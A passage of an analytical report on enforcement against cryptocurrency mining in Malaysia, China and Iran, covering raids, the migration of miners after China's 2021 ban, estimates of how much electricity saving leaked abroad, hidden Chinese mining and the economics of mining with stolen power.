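Police raided Manjung again in July 2025, after complaints about theft, and found 61 machines at nine sites (Malay Mail (2025)). In the December 2021 raid they had seized 1,720 machines at 30 premises, so the average farm had shrunk from 57 machines to seven. Miners may have learned to keep their farms small, although two operations are too few to establish a trend.

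People start again because mining with stolen electricity is profitable. A raid in Johor state in July 2026 stopped 71 machines that had run for about a month in four rented premises. According to Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent*, which relays a DW report, police estimated that the machines earned between €17,200 and €21,500 a month and used €14,500 worth of stolen electricity. If the miners had paid for the electricity, they would have kept only €2,700 to €7,000 a month before rent and other costs, instead of the full amount.

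Losing the machines is a limited penalty because a farm can earn back their cost within months. Police in Sepang, near Kuala Lumpur, estimated that five illegal farms each made a profit of RM15,000 to RM20,000 a month, and valued the equipment they seized at about RM171,600, or RM34,000 per farm (The Sun's *Sepang police raid five premises suspected of conducting illegal bitcoin mining activities*). At those rates, an owner would recover the cost in about two months. Police in Terengganu valued machines at RM5,000 each, and at that price recovery would take seven to ten months. The speed of detection therefore matters a great deal. A miner whom TNB finds within a month, as in Johor, probably loses money, while one who lasts a year can afford to buy new machines.

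Malaysian law allows much heavier penalties. For a first offence, a court can impose a fine of up to RM1 million, five years in prison or both, and for a repeat offence, RM5 million, ten years or both, according to the energy regulator, Suruhanjaya Tenaga (2022). But police made only about one arrest for every five raids. The farms need few staff, and those the police catch may be junior, like the four men arrested in Sepang, who were guards.

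TNB has sometimes pursued the owners of the buildings instead. In Malaysiakini's *Rumah jadi lombong Bitcoin, pemilik buntu dituntut RM100,000*, a landlord near Kuantan says he met his tenant only once and then received the rent through a cash deposit machine. TNB claimed more than RM500,000 from him for stolen power, then reduced the claim to RM100,000, which he said he still could not pay. Another owner had rented out her house for two years without suspecting anything. Such claims give landlords a strong reason to check on their tenants, but they also punish people who may have known nothing about the farm and leave the miner free to rent another house.

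In November 2025 a new Malaysian government committee discussed banning mining altogether. Its chairman, deputy energy minister Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, doubted that anyone could mine both legally and successfully in the country. A ban would let police close farms that pay for their electricity, but it would not help the national utility, TNB, find the ones that steal it. It would also give miners who now buy power openly a reason to hide.

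## Where the machines and the miners went

Malaysian miners who lost one rented house could start again in another. After China's 2021 ban, miners did the same across borders, and by January 2022 the world had more mining capacity than before the ban. The recovery came partly from new machines and partly from machines that Chinese farms had used before the ban, some of which had never left the country.

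### Moving with the seasons

Many Chinese miners were already used to moving, because they took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season and back each winter. Rauchs's shares for 2020 suggest that nearly half of the country's capacity changed province within months, although some of that apparent shift may have come from owners who ran old machines only when hydropower was cheapest. George and colleagues calculate that Sichuan and Yunnan together had 63% of Chinese hashrate in the wet months and 30% in the dry ones.

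Leaving the country was harder than moving with the seasons. In the seasonal moves, trucks carried machines between farms that already had buildings and power, and never crossed a customs border.

A few companies had begun to leave before the ban. Bit Digital, a New York company with most of its machines in China, started in 2020. Its chief strategy officer told fDi Intelligence that the move began in March that year, while Blockworks' *Bit Digital Cashes in on Chinese Mining Exodus* dates it to October. Rauchs told fDi Intelligence that miners had been worried about political and regulatory risk in China for about a year and a half before the ban.

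### Which countries gained

The table shows each country's estimated share of world hashrate. The estimates come from Rauchs and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, except for Canada's June share, which comes from fDi Intelligence.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% (42.7 EH/s) | 37.8% (71.0 EH/s) |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% (21.9 EH/s) | 13.2% (24.8 EH/s) |
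| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% (13.6 EH/s) | 4.7% (8.7 EH/s) |
| Canada | Just under 6% (June) | 9.6% (11.5 EH/s) | 6.5% (12.2 EH/s) |
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% (about 40 EH/s) |

Kazakhstan's capacity peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021, before power shortages and the internet shutdown reduced it. Its share fell much faster than its capacity because the rest of the world was growing. Canada added a little capacity but lost a third of its share for the same reason. Russia lost capacity, which surprised the Cambridge researchers because it was a neighbouring country with plentiful energy. They suggested that the Russian central bank's calls for a mining ban had put miners off.

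Some of the August figures for other countries probably include machines that were still in China, since miners there could hide their location by using foreign relays. This can't explain most of the American increase, because US capacity kept growing after Chinese mining reappeared in the data in September.

Global hashrate took about six months to recover from a six-week fall. It reached 140 EH/s by the end of September 2021, according to Hashrate Index, and in mid-October it was still about 15% below its peak (DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021)). On 21 December it reached 193.64 EH/s, which the Cambridge researchers describe as almost a full recovery, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s. Single-day figures are noisy, but the January data imply an average of about 188 EH/s, compared with 179 EH/s in early May 2021. Some in the industry had expected a slower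 recovery. A forecast on a livestream by Compass Mining, which sells mining machines and hosting, had put the next record in July or November 2022.

World hashrate rose by about 67 EH/s between August and January. China's reappearance in the data accounted for 40 EH/s of that and the United States for 28 EH/s, while gains and losses in other countries roughly cancelled out. The network's recovery is therefore a poor measure of how much mining moved abroad.

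### Moved machines and new ones

Growth in a country's hashrate also doesn't show whether the added machines came from Chinese farms or straight from a factory. Mott's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia* cites a Financial Times count that 14 large mining companies moved more than 2 million machines out of China. Another 700,000 stayed in storage because they were faulty or not worth shipping.

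The count of 2 million machines looks high for the capacity that China lost. Bit Digital's fleet averaged 56 TH/s per machine. At that speed, 2 million machines would compute about 110 EH/s, but all of China had 71 EH/s in May 2021, according to the Cambridge data. The count probably includes many older, slower machines, or new ones that left Chinese factories during the same months.

The Financial Times gave destinations for only about a fifth of the machines. The Russian hosting company BitRiver said it was housing 200,000 of them. The United States received 87,200, Kazakhstan slightly more, and Canada 35,400, according to Digital Money Box's *Russia Gets Bulk of Chinese Mining Machines Amid Miners’ Exodus, Report Reveals*. Smaller numbers went to Paraguay and Venezuela, which received more of the obsolete equipment (The Rio Times' *Russia, Venezuela and Paraguay benefit from the exodus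 of Chinese cryptocurrency miners*).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the American growth came from Chinese farms. At 56 TH/s each, 87,200 machines would compute about 5 EH/s, or 11% of the 45 EH/s that the United States gained between June 2021 and January 2022. If the untraced machines were split among countries in the same proportions as the traced ones, Chinese farms would account for about half of the growth.

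New machines account for much of the rest. In June 2021 Fred Thiel, chief executive of the American company Marathon Digital, told The Information that the company was adding 100,000 machines of 100 TH/s each in a year. Together they would provide 10 EH/s, a seventh of what China lost. Compass Mining attributed most of the new capacity in the early recovery to machines that miners had bought the year before.

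The ban also encouraged miners elsewhere to expand. Bitcoin's software issues about 900 new bitcoins a day however many machines are running, so when Chinese machines stopped, every remaining machine earned more. Earnings per terahash more than doubled between June and August 2021, according to Bitcoin Magazine, partly because the price of bitcoin recovered. Machine prices had also halved. Even if China had confiscated all its miners' machines, miners abroad would have had good reason to buy new ones to replace the lost capacity.

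### Mining equipment in customs records

To look for the move in trade statistics, George and colleagues compared China's exports of mining machines and hashboards (the circuit boards that carry the mining chips) with its exports of similar computer products. After the ban, exports of mining equipment to six established mining countries rose by 30% relative to exports of the other products.

The United States had the largest increase of any single country, at $33.8 million a month, and George and colleagues describe it as the main destination. The other five countries had an average increase of $11.1 million each, or $55.5 million together. That estimate is less certain, but a good part of the extra equipment may have gone to countries that the paper excludes from its main calculation of the ban's side effects.

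American import records show a larger rise. Imports of mining machines from all countries grew by $209 million a month, or 58%, relative to similar products, but only $39 million of the increase came directly from China. Some of the rest may have been Chinese machines shipped through other countries, perhaps to avoid the 25% US tariff on computers from China, or new equipment made elsewhere. Imports peaked several months after the ban, and George and colleagues conclude that growing American demand caused the increase, not just Chinese miners getting rid of idle machines.

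### What slowed the move

Bit Digital had about 35,000 machines in China on 30 April 2021. Over the next two months it sold about 11,000 because they would earn too little or were unfit for the journey, according to The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US*. Another 14,500 were on their way to the United States. *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021) reports that 9,484 were still in Sichuan at the end of June. The company hoped to have them all in North America by the end of September, more than a year after it had started moving.

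Shipping was expensive but could be fast. Mining machines break easily when shaken, and a warehouse in Shenzhen had to clean, test and repair dirty or rusty ones before loading them onto planes. The pandemic had pushed up freight costs, and the US tariff added $3,000 to the price of a new machine, which was about $12,000. Yet BIT Mining lost power at its Sichuan site on the evening of 19 June and expected its first 320 machines in Kazakhstan to be running by 27 June (Forkast).

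Miners had more trouble finding somewhere to plug the machines in. Forkast reported that BIT Mining later had 3,819 machines running in Kazakhstan and another 4,033 there waiting to go online. The American hosting company Compute North received more requests from Chinese miners than it had room for and began developing five new sites. BitRiver said the market's problem had changed from a lack of equipment to "a lack of space for its placement". Idle machines could help explain why Russia lost hashrate despite receiving so many.

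New sites also needed electricity, and in Kazakhstan the grid could not support the growth. Miners can get a site running sooner by reusing an industrial site that already has a large power supply. Bit Digital, for example, moved into a former industrial plant near Buffalo, New York.

Money and legal disputes held back smaller owners. Compass Mining reports that some had to settle contracts and profit-sharing agreements before they could leave. Others sold their machines gradually to avoid driving down the price. Compass expected most of China's Antminer S9s, an old Bitmain model, to stay switched off indefinitely.

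Some owners had no machines left to move. Alex Loh, a miner who later worked in South-East Asia, said authorities had seized about 3,000 of his machines in Inner Mongolia and that a 120 MW site he part-owned in Sichuan had met a similar fate (The Star's *Bitcoin miners pivot to South-East Asia after China crackdown* (2024)). Confiscation removes equipment but leaves owners their skills and contacts, and Loh went back into mining.

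Other Chinese owners set up in the United States. Fortune (2024) cites a New York Times investigation that found Chinese-owned or Chinese-run mines in at least 12 states, using as much energy as 1.5 million homes. At about 900 kWh per home per month, that is a continuous load of roughly 1.8 GW.

### Electricity use in American mining states

George and colleagues measured the effect on American electricity use by comparing five mining states (Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California) with the other 43 mainland states, using the same method as for China. Consumption in the average mining state rose by 416 GWh a month, or 2.4%, after the ban. The total for the five states was 2,078 GWh a month, equivalent to a continuous load of 2.8 GW. Businesses and industry accounted for the whole increase.

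The total is roughly the power that the growth in mining would require. If machines used 50 joules per trillion guesses, the 45 EH/s that the whole country gained by January 2022 would draw about 2.3 GW.

The estimates for individual states fit less well. Georgia had 31% of American Bitcoin mining at the end of 2021 and California had 8%, but the estimated increase was 172 GWh a month in Georgia and 759 GWh in California. Other industries probably caused much of California's increase. George and colleagues found no press reports of large mining farms there, and when they moved California to the comparison group, the average rise in the remaining four states was 313 GWh.

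Old coal plants supplied some of the extra power. George and colleagues examined 1,250 fossil-fuel power plants and counted those above the median age as old. After the ban, the average old coal plant in a mining state produced 42 GWh a month more than its counterparts in other states, equal to about 10% of earlier output. The gap arose partly because old coal plants in other states were cutting production, so mining seems to have kept up output at some plants that would otherwise have reduced it. Gas plants and newer coal plants showed no clear change.

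### How much of China's saving leaked away

Economists use the word leakage for the share of a rule's effect that disappears because the activity moves somewhere else. George and colleagues calculated it from a joint analysis of Chinese provinces and American states:

leakage = extra use in US mining states / fall in Chinese mining provinces

= (419 GWh × 5) / (1,692 GWh × 4) = 2,095 / 6,768 = 31%

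The same calculation for fossil-fuel generation gives 37%. Both results are probably too low because the Chinese figures include the American increase. Without that increase, electricity use fell by 1,273 GWh per Chinese province. The table shows how the result changes with this correction and with the separate estimates for each country.

| Method | Extra in US states (GWh a month) | Fall in Chinese provinces (GWh a month) | Leakage |
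|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, as published | 2,095 | 6,768 | 31% |
| Electricity use, corrected | 2,095 | 5,092 | 41% |
| Fossil generation, as published | 2,130 | 5,684 | 37% |
| Fossil generation, corrected | 2,130 | 3,980 | 54% |
| Electricity use, separate estimates | 2,078 | 4,679 | 44% |
| Electricity use, separate estimates without California | 1,252 | 4,679 | 27% |

A range of roughly a quarter to a half is more defensible than a single figure, though even this range doesn't allow for the wide margin of error in the Chinese estimate.

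The calculation also omits every country except China and the United States. The most important omission is Kazakhstan, where the grid operator put the mining load at over 1,000 MW in October 2021, which would use 730 GWh a month. If the ban had caused all of that load, including it would raise the corrected 41% to 55%, but some of the machines were there before the ban. The estimate also omits growth in other American states and any Chinese farms that switched to unrecorded hydropower.

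Other errors push the leakage estimate up instead. American miners were already expanding before May 2021, and the method removes only each state's steady trend. If their growth would have sped up anyway, because bitcoin was expensive or machines ordered earlier were arriving, the calculation wrongly counts the extra growth as leakage. The data end in July 2023, so they provide little evidence about the longer term.

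World hashrate recovered completely, although much of the electricity use did not come back. This is possible because newer machines are more efficient. Replacing China's lost 71 EH/s with machines like Marathon's, at 100 TH/s and about 3 kW each, would take 710,000 machines drawing 2.1 GW, a third of the 6.4 GW drop in electricity use in China's mining provinces.

### Ethereum's miners find other coins

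Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake on 15 September 2022. Proof of stake selects who adds the next block in proportion to the coins they have pledged as a deposit, and it uses an estimated 99.95% less electricity. Ethereum's miners mostly used GPUs, so they could keep working without moving their machines.

George and colleagues compared the hashrates of other currencies just before and after the switch. Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, which GPUs can mine, had some of their largest daily increases ever. Bitcoin's hashrate hardly changed, because GPUs can't mine it profitably. George and colleagues expect AI hardware, which is also mainly GPUs, to be easier to reuse than mining ASICs.

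They estimate that this reuse undid about 30% of the saving. Ethereum's hashrate before the switch was about 830 TH/s, and those of five other currencies rose by a combined 245 TH/s:

(140 + 15 + 30 + 35 + 25) / 830 = 245 / 830 = 30%

The numbers are for Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin, Ergo, Litecoin and Dogecoin, in that order. George and colleagues call the result a rough approximation, because a guess in one currency can take more work than a guess in another. Including Litecoin and Dogecoin is also a problem, because their miners mainly use ASICs. Without them the result is 22%. Ethereum Classic allows the fairest comparison, because its puzzle is almost the same as Ethereum's was, and it alone accounts for 17%.

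Their estimate of the electricity saved is much less believable. They find that American consumption fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GW at the switch, depending on how many days they include. But they also compare Ethereum's total energy use before the switch with that of Paraguay or Ghana, each of which uses roughly 20 TWh of electricity a year, or 2.3 GW. Even the lowest estimate implies that American miners alone saved about three times what the whole network had used. The switch came in mid-September, when demand for air conditioning drops, and the adjustment for weather may not have removed all of that effect. The 30% figure doesn't depend on this estimate, because it comes only from hashrates.

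It's unclear whether reuse grew or shrank after the first days. George and colleagues consider 30% a lower bound, since GPUs sold to other industries would take longer to be put back into use. However, the smaller currencies pay out a limited number of coins, so each miner's earnings fell as more GPUs began mining them. Some owners who switched in September may soon have turned their machines off.

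## Hidden mining in China after the ban

Some of the machines that Chinese miners switched off in June 2021 were soon running again inside the country. The Cambridge researchers' map showed no mining in China in July or August. In September it showed 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total, which put China second to the United States. In January 2022 China's share was still 21.11%.

### Two months at zero

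The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) doubted that miners had built up that much capacity within a month, because it takes time to find or build hidden sites on that scale. It thought many had been mining during the summer behind foreign proxy servers, then switched to proxies inside China as they grew more confident, so they began to appear there on the map.

CCAF's figures support this explanation. They imply that world hashrate rose from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September, while hashrate outside China apparently fell from 121 to 106 EH/s. A real fall of that size is unlikely, because mining was very profitable and companies abroad were adding machines. Even American hashrate seemed to drop from 43 to 38 EH/s, based on the September share of 27.7% in the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last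 year*. About half of China's sudden return therefore probably came from machines that were already running in August but had been counted in other countries.

Some of those machines may have been counted under Ireland and Germany. Rauchs put the two countries' combined share of world hashrate at 9.2% in August, or about 11 EH/s, and attributed this to miners rerouting their connections.

However, few Chinese machines can have run continuously through the summer. At its low point in early July, the network was about 96 EH/s below its level in early May, and Chinese machines had supplied only 71 EH/s of that level. Many hidden miners must have stopped in June and restarted within weeks. The American broadcaster CNBC reported in December 2021 that some smaller operators had doubted that Beijing was serious, so they switched off, waited a few weeks and came back with more precautions.

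The electricity data also show that a lot of mining stopped, but they are hard to reconcile with how much mining returned. George and colleagues estimated that the four main mining provinces used 6.4 GW less after the ban. By January 2022 China was back to about 40 EH/s, 31 EH/s less than before the ban. If that 31 EH/s had used 6.4 GW, the machines would have needed 206 joules per trillion guesses, about twice what even old models use.

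Unrecorded off-grid power could explain part of the mismatch, and so could Inner Mongolia's doubtful figure. Without that province, the drop is 2.5 GW, which works out to a believable 81 joules per trillion guesses.

The electricity figures are therefore good evidence that recorded consumption fell and stayed lower, but they could leave out miners who restarted beside a private dam. The pool data could include those miners if they connected from Chinese addresses. The map's September figure is better evidence than its earlier zero, because hardly any miners abroad would have wanted to pretend they were in China.

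### How miners hid

CNBC interviewed a miner in Sichuan, nicknamed Ben, who had about 6,000 machines. He spread 1,000 of them across the country and ran them on grid electricity from industrial power lines that his friends let him use. The other 5,000 ran on hydropower at a 12 MW site and an 8 MW site in Sichuan. Ben said any site above 1 MW now counted as sizeable. Before the ban, the warehouse in Heishui had held 80,000 machines.

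Grid power was expensive, so Ben preferred small dams with no connection to the main grid. At one site he had paid a one-off fee to lease an entire power plant.

He also had to disguise his internet traffic, because thousands of machines sending results from one rural address would look suspicious. A mining pool helped him set up a server that combined the machines' connections, so the farm looked like five machines to anyone watching the network. Other foreign pools supplied software that encrypted the traffic to resemble ordinary web use. Some pools also stopped signing the blocks that Chinese miners had helped find, which hid how much business the pools were doing with those miners.

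The authorities detected Ben's farm anyway. According to Ben, the state-owned company China Telecom looks for signs of mining and reports them to the central government, which alerts the province or town. Local officials then telephone the power plant. In Ben's case, the plant's owner liked him and covered for him. Ben switched off for a few days, masked his traffic better and started again. This kind of check is weak because the final step relies on a person who earns money from the miner.

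Medium-sized miners had fewer options. They were too large to hide at full capacity, and machine prices had collapsed because so many people were selling. One expert told CNBC that they were "100% screwed". Owners still had a reason to keep their machines, because bitcoin gave them access to foreign currency despite China's strict limits on moving money abroad. In 2022 a Chinese firm that repaired mining machines told Forkast that most of its customers were still in the country.

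Miners also hid far from the old mining provinces. In November 2021 the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 counted an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day, most of them in the coastal provinces of Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong. That count can't be converted into hashrate, because an address may belong to one computer or hide a farm like Ben's. Some of these miners used their employers' electricity. In Jiangsu, 21% of the addresses belonged to state-owned institutions. In Zhejiang, the Party's anti-corruption agency reported penalties for nearly 50 people, 21 of whom worked for state companies or Party bodies.

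CNBC's sources estimated that up to 20% of the world's miners were in China, five months before CCAF published a similar figure. Kevin Zhang of the mining company Foundry expected the share to fall to 5% once the rainy season ended and hydropower dams ran low. CCAF's figure for January, well into the dry season, was 21%, so many hidden miners must have had electricity that did not depend on summer rain.

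### A return to Xinjiang

CCAF's map ends in January 2022, so later estimates come mainly from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the American mining company Luxor. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at about 145 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025, or 14.1% of the world total. Only the United States and Russia had more. China's estimated hashrate was twice what it had been just before the ban, but newer machines use less electricity per hash, so its power use did not have to double. At the network's average efficiency, 145 EH/s would use about 3 GW.

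According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), the estimate is a weighted blend of data on mining pools, trade in mining machines, and use of firmware, the software built into the machines. Luxor runs a pool, sells firmware and trades machines, so it has information that outsiders lack. Using sales as well as internet addresses also makes the estimate less vulnerable to proxies. But the 14% is best treated as an informed estimate, because the description does not give the weights or a margin of error, and a machine sold in China may end up elsewhere.

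Much of the growth was reportedly in Xinjiang, although Hashrate Index doesn't break down its China figures by region. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites people in the mining machine trade who said brokers had shipped notable batches of machines to farms there throughout 2025, but the publication could not verify this. It also mentions unconfirmed, anonymous social media posts claiming that authorities had raided farms in Xinjiang and seized hundreds of thousands of machines.

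Xinjiang has the electricity for hidden mining. Wind and solar capacity there grew by an average of 20.79% a year from 2014 to 2023, a more than fivefold increase, according to an August 2026 article from the National Bureau of Statistics of China. The regional government promotes the resulting cheap power to data centres, including those that train AI models.

Some of that data-centre capacity was still idle in early 2026. Tiger Brokers' *Xinjiang Industrial Parks Undergo Intelligent Transformation to Foster New Vitality* describes a computing centre with a planned capacity of more than 60,000 petaflops (a measure of computing speed), of which 7,500 were in use in January. Neither article mentions mining, so they show only that Xinjiang had cheap power and room for more computers. A data centre could be a good disguise for a mining farm, as Fuzhou's "supercomputing centre" had been.

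### The reported shutdown of December 2025

For a few days in mid-December 2025, the industry believed that China had shut down a large part of this hidden mining. On 13 December Jack Jianping Kong, who runs the chip company Nano Labs, posted that miners in Xinjiang were under new scrutiny. He soon added that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day, or 8%, and that at least 400,000 machines in China had stopped.

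Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported that several industry sources had confirmed the shutdown. One said the central government had begun a long inspection after some operators promoted their sites on social media. Harper estimated that the idled machines had drawn 1.3 to 1.63 GW. Zhang, by then at another company, suggested that as many as 500,000 machines had stopped.

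These numbers are hard to reconcile, because 400,000 machines would each have to compute 250 TH/s to provide 100 EH/s. Harper's power estimate assumes an older model, the Antminer S19. Even Bitmain's 2022 flagship runs at 140 TH/s, so 400,000 of them would provide only 56 EH/s.

The 8% fall was also weak evidence by itself. The difference between two one-day estimates has a sampling error of nearly 12%, so a drop of this size often happens by chance. The seven-day average, which was more informative, had fallen 5.6% since 12 December, from 1,125 to 1,062 EH/s. Some machines had probably stopped, but the average did not show where they were.

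Mining pools publish their hashrates in real time, and TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* used these figures to look for the missing machines. The largest falls on Monday 15 December were at Foundry and Luxor, two pools that mainly serve North America. Together they lost about 200 EH/s, and Foundry lost about 180 EH/s of this within hours. The likely cause was a cold snap in the United States, which had led many American miners to cut their power use.

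Five pools with Chinese origins lost about 100 EH/s in total, which matches Kong's claim. But these pools have customers all over the world. ViaBTC has many in Russia, and some American farms linked to Bitmain connect to Antpool, so cold weather in the United States could also have reduced Antpool's hashrate.

The recovery was better evidence of what had happened in China. By 17 December the combined hashrate of the major pools was only about 20 EH/s below its pre-dip level. A day later Foundry and Luxor had more than recovered, while SpiderPool, one of the five pools with Chinese origins, was still down about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag concluded that SpiderPool may have had an unusually large number of customers in Xinjiang.

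However, the 20 EH/s estimate covers only the lasting loss. Some miners in Xinjiang may have switched off to avoid the inspectors and restarted a few days later, so the Chinese loss could have been much larger for a day or two. It could have reached 100 EH/s only if almost the entire drop at the five pools came from China.

The effect on other currencies may have been larger. Litecoin's hashrate fell by about a fifth on the same Monday, from 3.38 to 2.65 PH/s, and had barely recovered by 18 December. Litecoin miners use different ASICs from Bitcoin miners, so an analyst who tracked only Bitcoin would have missed the drop.

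The larger claim persisted after the pool data had undermined it. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, lowered Hashrate Index's estimate for China by 20 EH/s but still wrote that about 400,000 machines had gone offline. Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* presented the 400,000 machines and 1.3 GW as the result of a raid in January 2026. A reader could easily mistake this repetition for independent confirmation.

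### Enforcement and estimates in 2026

On 6 February 2026 eight central government bodies issued Notice No. 42 on cryptocurrency. The signatories included the central bank, the national planning agency and the public security ministry, and the State Council approved the notice, according to Conventus Law's *China*. It replaced the September 2021 notice on trading.

China's Document No. 42 on virtual currency changed little for miners. The lawyers 廖 and 夏 (2026), in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, list mining among the areas where the old policy continues, which means authorities must still find and close existing projects and strictly forbid new ones. The main additions concern stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, and digital tokens that represent assets such as property.

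Hashrate Index's estimates for China continued to fall during 2026. The table compares them with those for the United States, which has no national ban.

| Quarter | China | United States | World | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 145 EH/s | 389 EH/s | About 1,030 EH/s | 14.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 125 EH/s | 400 EH/s | 1,066 EH/s | 11.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 120 EH/s | 375 EH/s | 1,004 EH/s | 12.0% |
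| Q3 2026 | 115 EH/s | 345 EH/s | 940 EH/s | 12.2% |

The first drop probably reflects enforcement, because China lost 14% while the United States gained 3%. Low earnings alone could explain the later drops, because China lost 8% between the first and third quarters while the United States lost 14%. In the third-quarter update, however, Philpot attributes China's decline to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang and the worldwide decline to low earnings.

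### Unable or unwilling

China may lack the means to find hidden farms, or officials may be choosing to leave them alone. Ben's methods show that detection is difficult. If China's roughly 3 GW of mining were split into 1 MW sites, inspectors would have to find 3,000 of them, many beside small dams in the mountains. Xinjiang covers about a sixth of China's land area, and much of the region is nearly empty.

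Official tolerance seems to explain the return to Xinjiang better than difficulty of detection does. Coal plants supplied miners there before the ban, and CNBC reported that these were easier to trace than small dams. Miners also advertised their farms on social media, which they would hardly have done if they feared arrest. According to TheEnergyMag, authorities tolerated mining in remote parts of the region as long as operators kept quiet, and the public boasting may have prompted the December inspection. Hashrate Index likewise calls some Chinese mining "semi-tolerated", and Harper writes that favouritism towards people close to the Communist Party has kept it going.

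All three are industry publications, and none names a protected miner or an official who protected one. But the earlier penalties in Zhejiang show that people inside state bodies took part in mining.

Each explanation is probably right for some places. Small sites on private hydropower are hard to find even for officials who want to close them. A large farm in Xinjiang can't easily run for long without its electricity supplier knowing, and a supplier with surplus wind or solar power gains nothing by reporting a paying customer. Beijing could change that supplier's incentives, as it did in 2021 by pressuring provincial leaders. It's unclear whether Notice No. 42 has led to similar pressure.

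## Iran and Venezuela: bans undermined by cheap power and protected miners

Iran cuts off its licensed cryptocurrency miners for about four months every summer, and its state electricity company, Tavanir, says it has found about 300,000 unlicensed machines. In 2024 Venezuela announced that it would disconnect every mining farm. Both countries sell electricity for a small fraction of what it costs to produce, which gives miners a strong reason to hide. The state has also reportedly been involved in mining in both countries.

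### Licences and seasonal bans in Iran

Tavanir began looking for mining farms in 2019. According to Al Jazeera's *Iran's cryptocurrency miners are feeling the heat this summer*, industrial power then usually cost about 1 US cent per kWh and sometimes as little as 0.6 cents. A Tavanir spokesman blamed mining for a 7% rise in electricity use in the month to 21 June. The company's chief executive sent provincial distributors a "most urgent" letter telling them to find the farms and cut their power until the government wrote rules for mining.

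That summer, the government recognised mining as an industry, required miners to have a licence and charged licensed miners a rate linked to the price of exported electricity, far above what other customers paid. By 2020 it had issued about 1,000 licences, but most mining remained unlicensed, according to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site.

Licensed miners were the first to lose power when supply ran short. During the blackouts of January 2021, Tavanir temporarily shut a licensed Iranian-Chinese farm in Rafsanjan after a video of its machines spread online. Yeni Safak reports that the farm used 175 MW of the 600 MW that Iran had allotted to all licensed miners. Peak demand at the time was about 41,000 MW, so the full allotment was only about 1.5% of it.

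On 26 May 2021, after more blackouts in major cities, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining with immediate effect until 22 September (Sykes (2021), in *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*). The government let miners restart in the autumn, then shut them down again from 28 December until mid-March. Tully (2022), in *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe*, reports an official estimate that mining used 3% to 4% of the grid's electricity. He adds that unlicensed miners produced well over 60% of Iran's bitcoin.

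The summer ban has since become routine. Hadi Sefidmou, who runs Tavanir's campaign against illegal mining, told the Iranian news agency ILNA that licensed farms may not operate from the start of Khordad to the end of Shahrivar (22 May to 22 September), almost the same dates as in 2021. Licensed miners pay more for electricity and can't operate for a third of the year.

In a 2026 interview with the news agency ISNA, reprinted in the newspaper Kayhan, Sefidmou said that hidden miners use as much electricity in hot weather as in cold, and that licensed mining is now very small. The summer stop therefore saves little electricity and, as in Kazakhstan, mostly penalises owners who registered.

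### Why hidden mining pays

A simple calculation shows how little the risk of losing a machine matters when electricity costs almost nothing:

expected monthly gain = earnings − electricity − (chance of seizure × price of the machine)

In mid-November 2026, a 3 kW machine running at 140 TH/s earned about $128 in 30 days and used 2,160 kWh. Suppose a replacement costs $1,200, roughly the value that police in Terengganu, Malaysia, put on each machine they seized.

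Tavanir's figures suggest that inspectors find about 0.6% of illegal mining machines a month. They found 18,360 in about the first half of the Iranian year that began in March 2026, according to the Young Journalists Club, a news agency belonging to Iran's state broadcaster, and Tavanir thinks more than 500,000 are running illegally. The table uses a higher seizure risk of 1% a month, which costs the owner $12 a month on average.

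| Source of electricity | Price per kWh | Monthly electricity cost | Expected monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | 0 | 0 | $116 |
| Iranian farm tariff | 21 tomans (0.02 cents) | $0.50 | $115 |
| Typical price miners pay worldwide | 4.5 cents | $97 | $19 |
| Iranian price without subsidy | About 5,500 tomans (6.3 cents) | $137 | −$21 |

Mohammad Allahdad, Tavanir's chief executive, gave the Iranian prices in a 2026 interview with the state broadcaster IRIB. The dollar figures use a July 2025 exchange rate of about 87,000 tomans to the dollar. If the toman has weakened since then, as seems likely after the war of 2026, the unsubsidised price in dollars is lower and some miners could afford it.

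Seizures would cancel out the earnings of a miner using stolen power only if inspectors took nearly 11% of all machines every month, almost 20 times the rate in Tavanir's figures. Even if those figures were far off and only 100,000 machines were running, the monthly risk of seizure would be about 3%, and hidden mining would still be profitable.

### Seizures, rewards and the campaigns of 2026

In February 2025 Tavanir said it had confiscated over 240,000 machines that used about 800 MW, according to IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, reported in *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* that the seizures took place over the previous three years.

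The figure of 240,000 machines probably covers 2019 to early 2025, not just the last three years of that period, for an average of 3,000 to 4,000 a month. In 2026 Sefidmou put the total since 2019 at just over 290,000. Inspectors added about 50,000 of those after early 2025, so if they had found the other 240,000 in only three years, they would have found almost none from 2019 to 2021, when they were already seizing machines.

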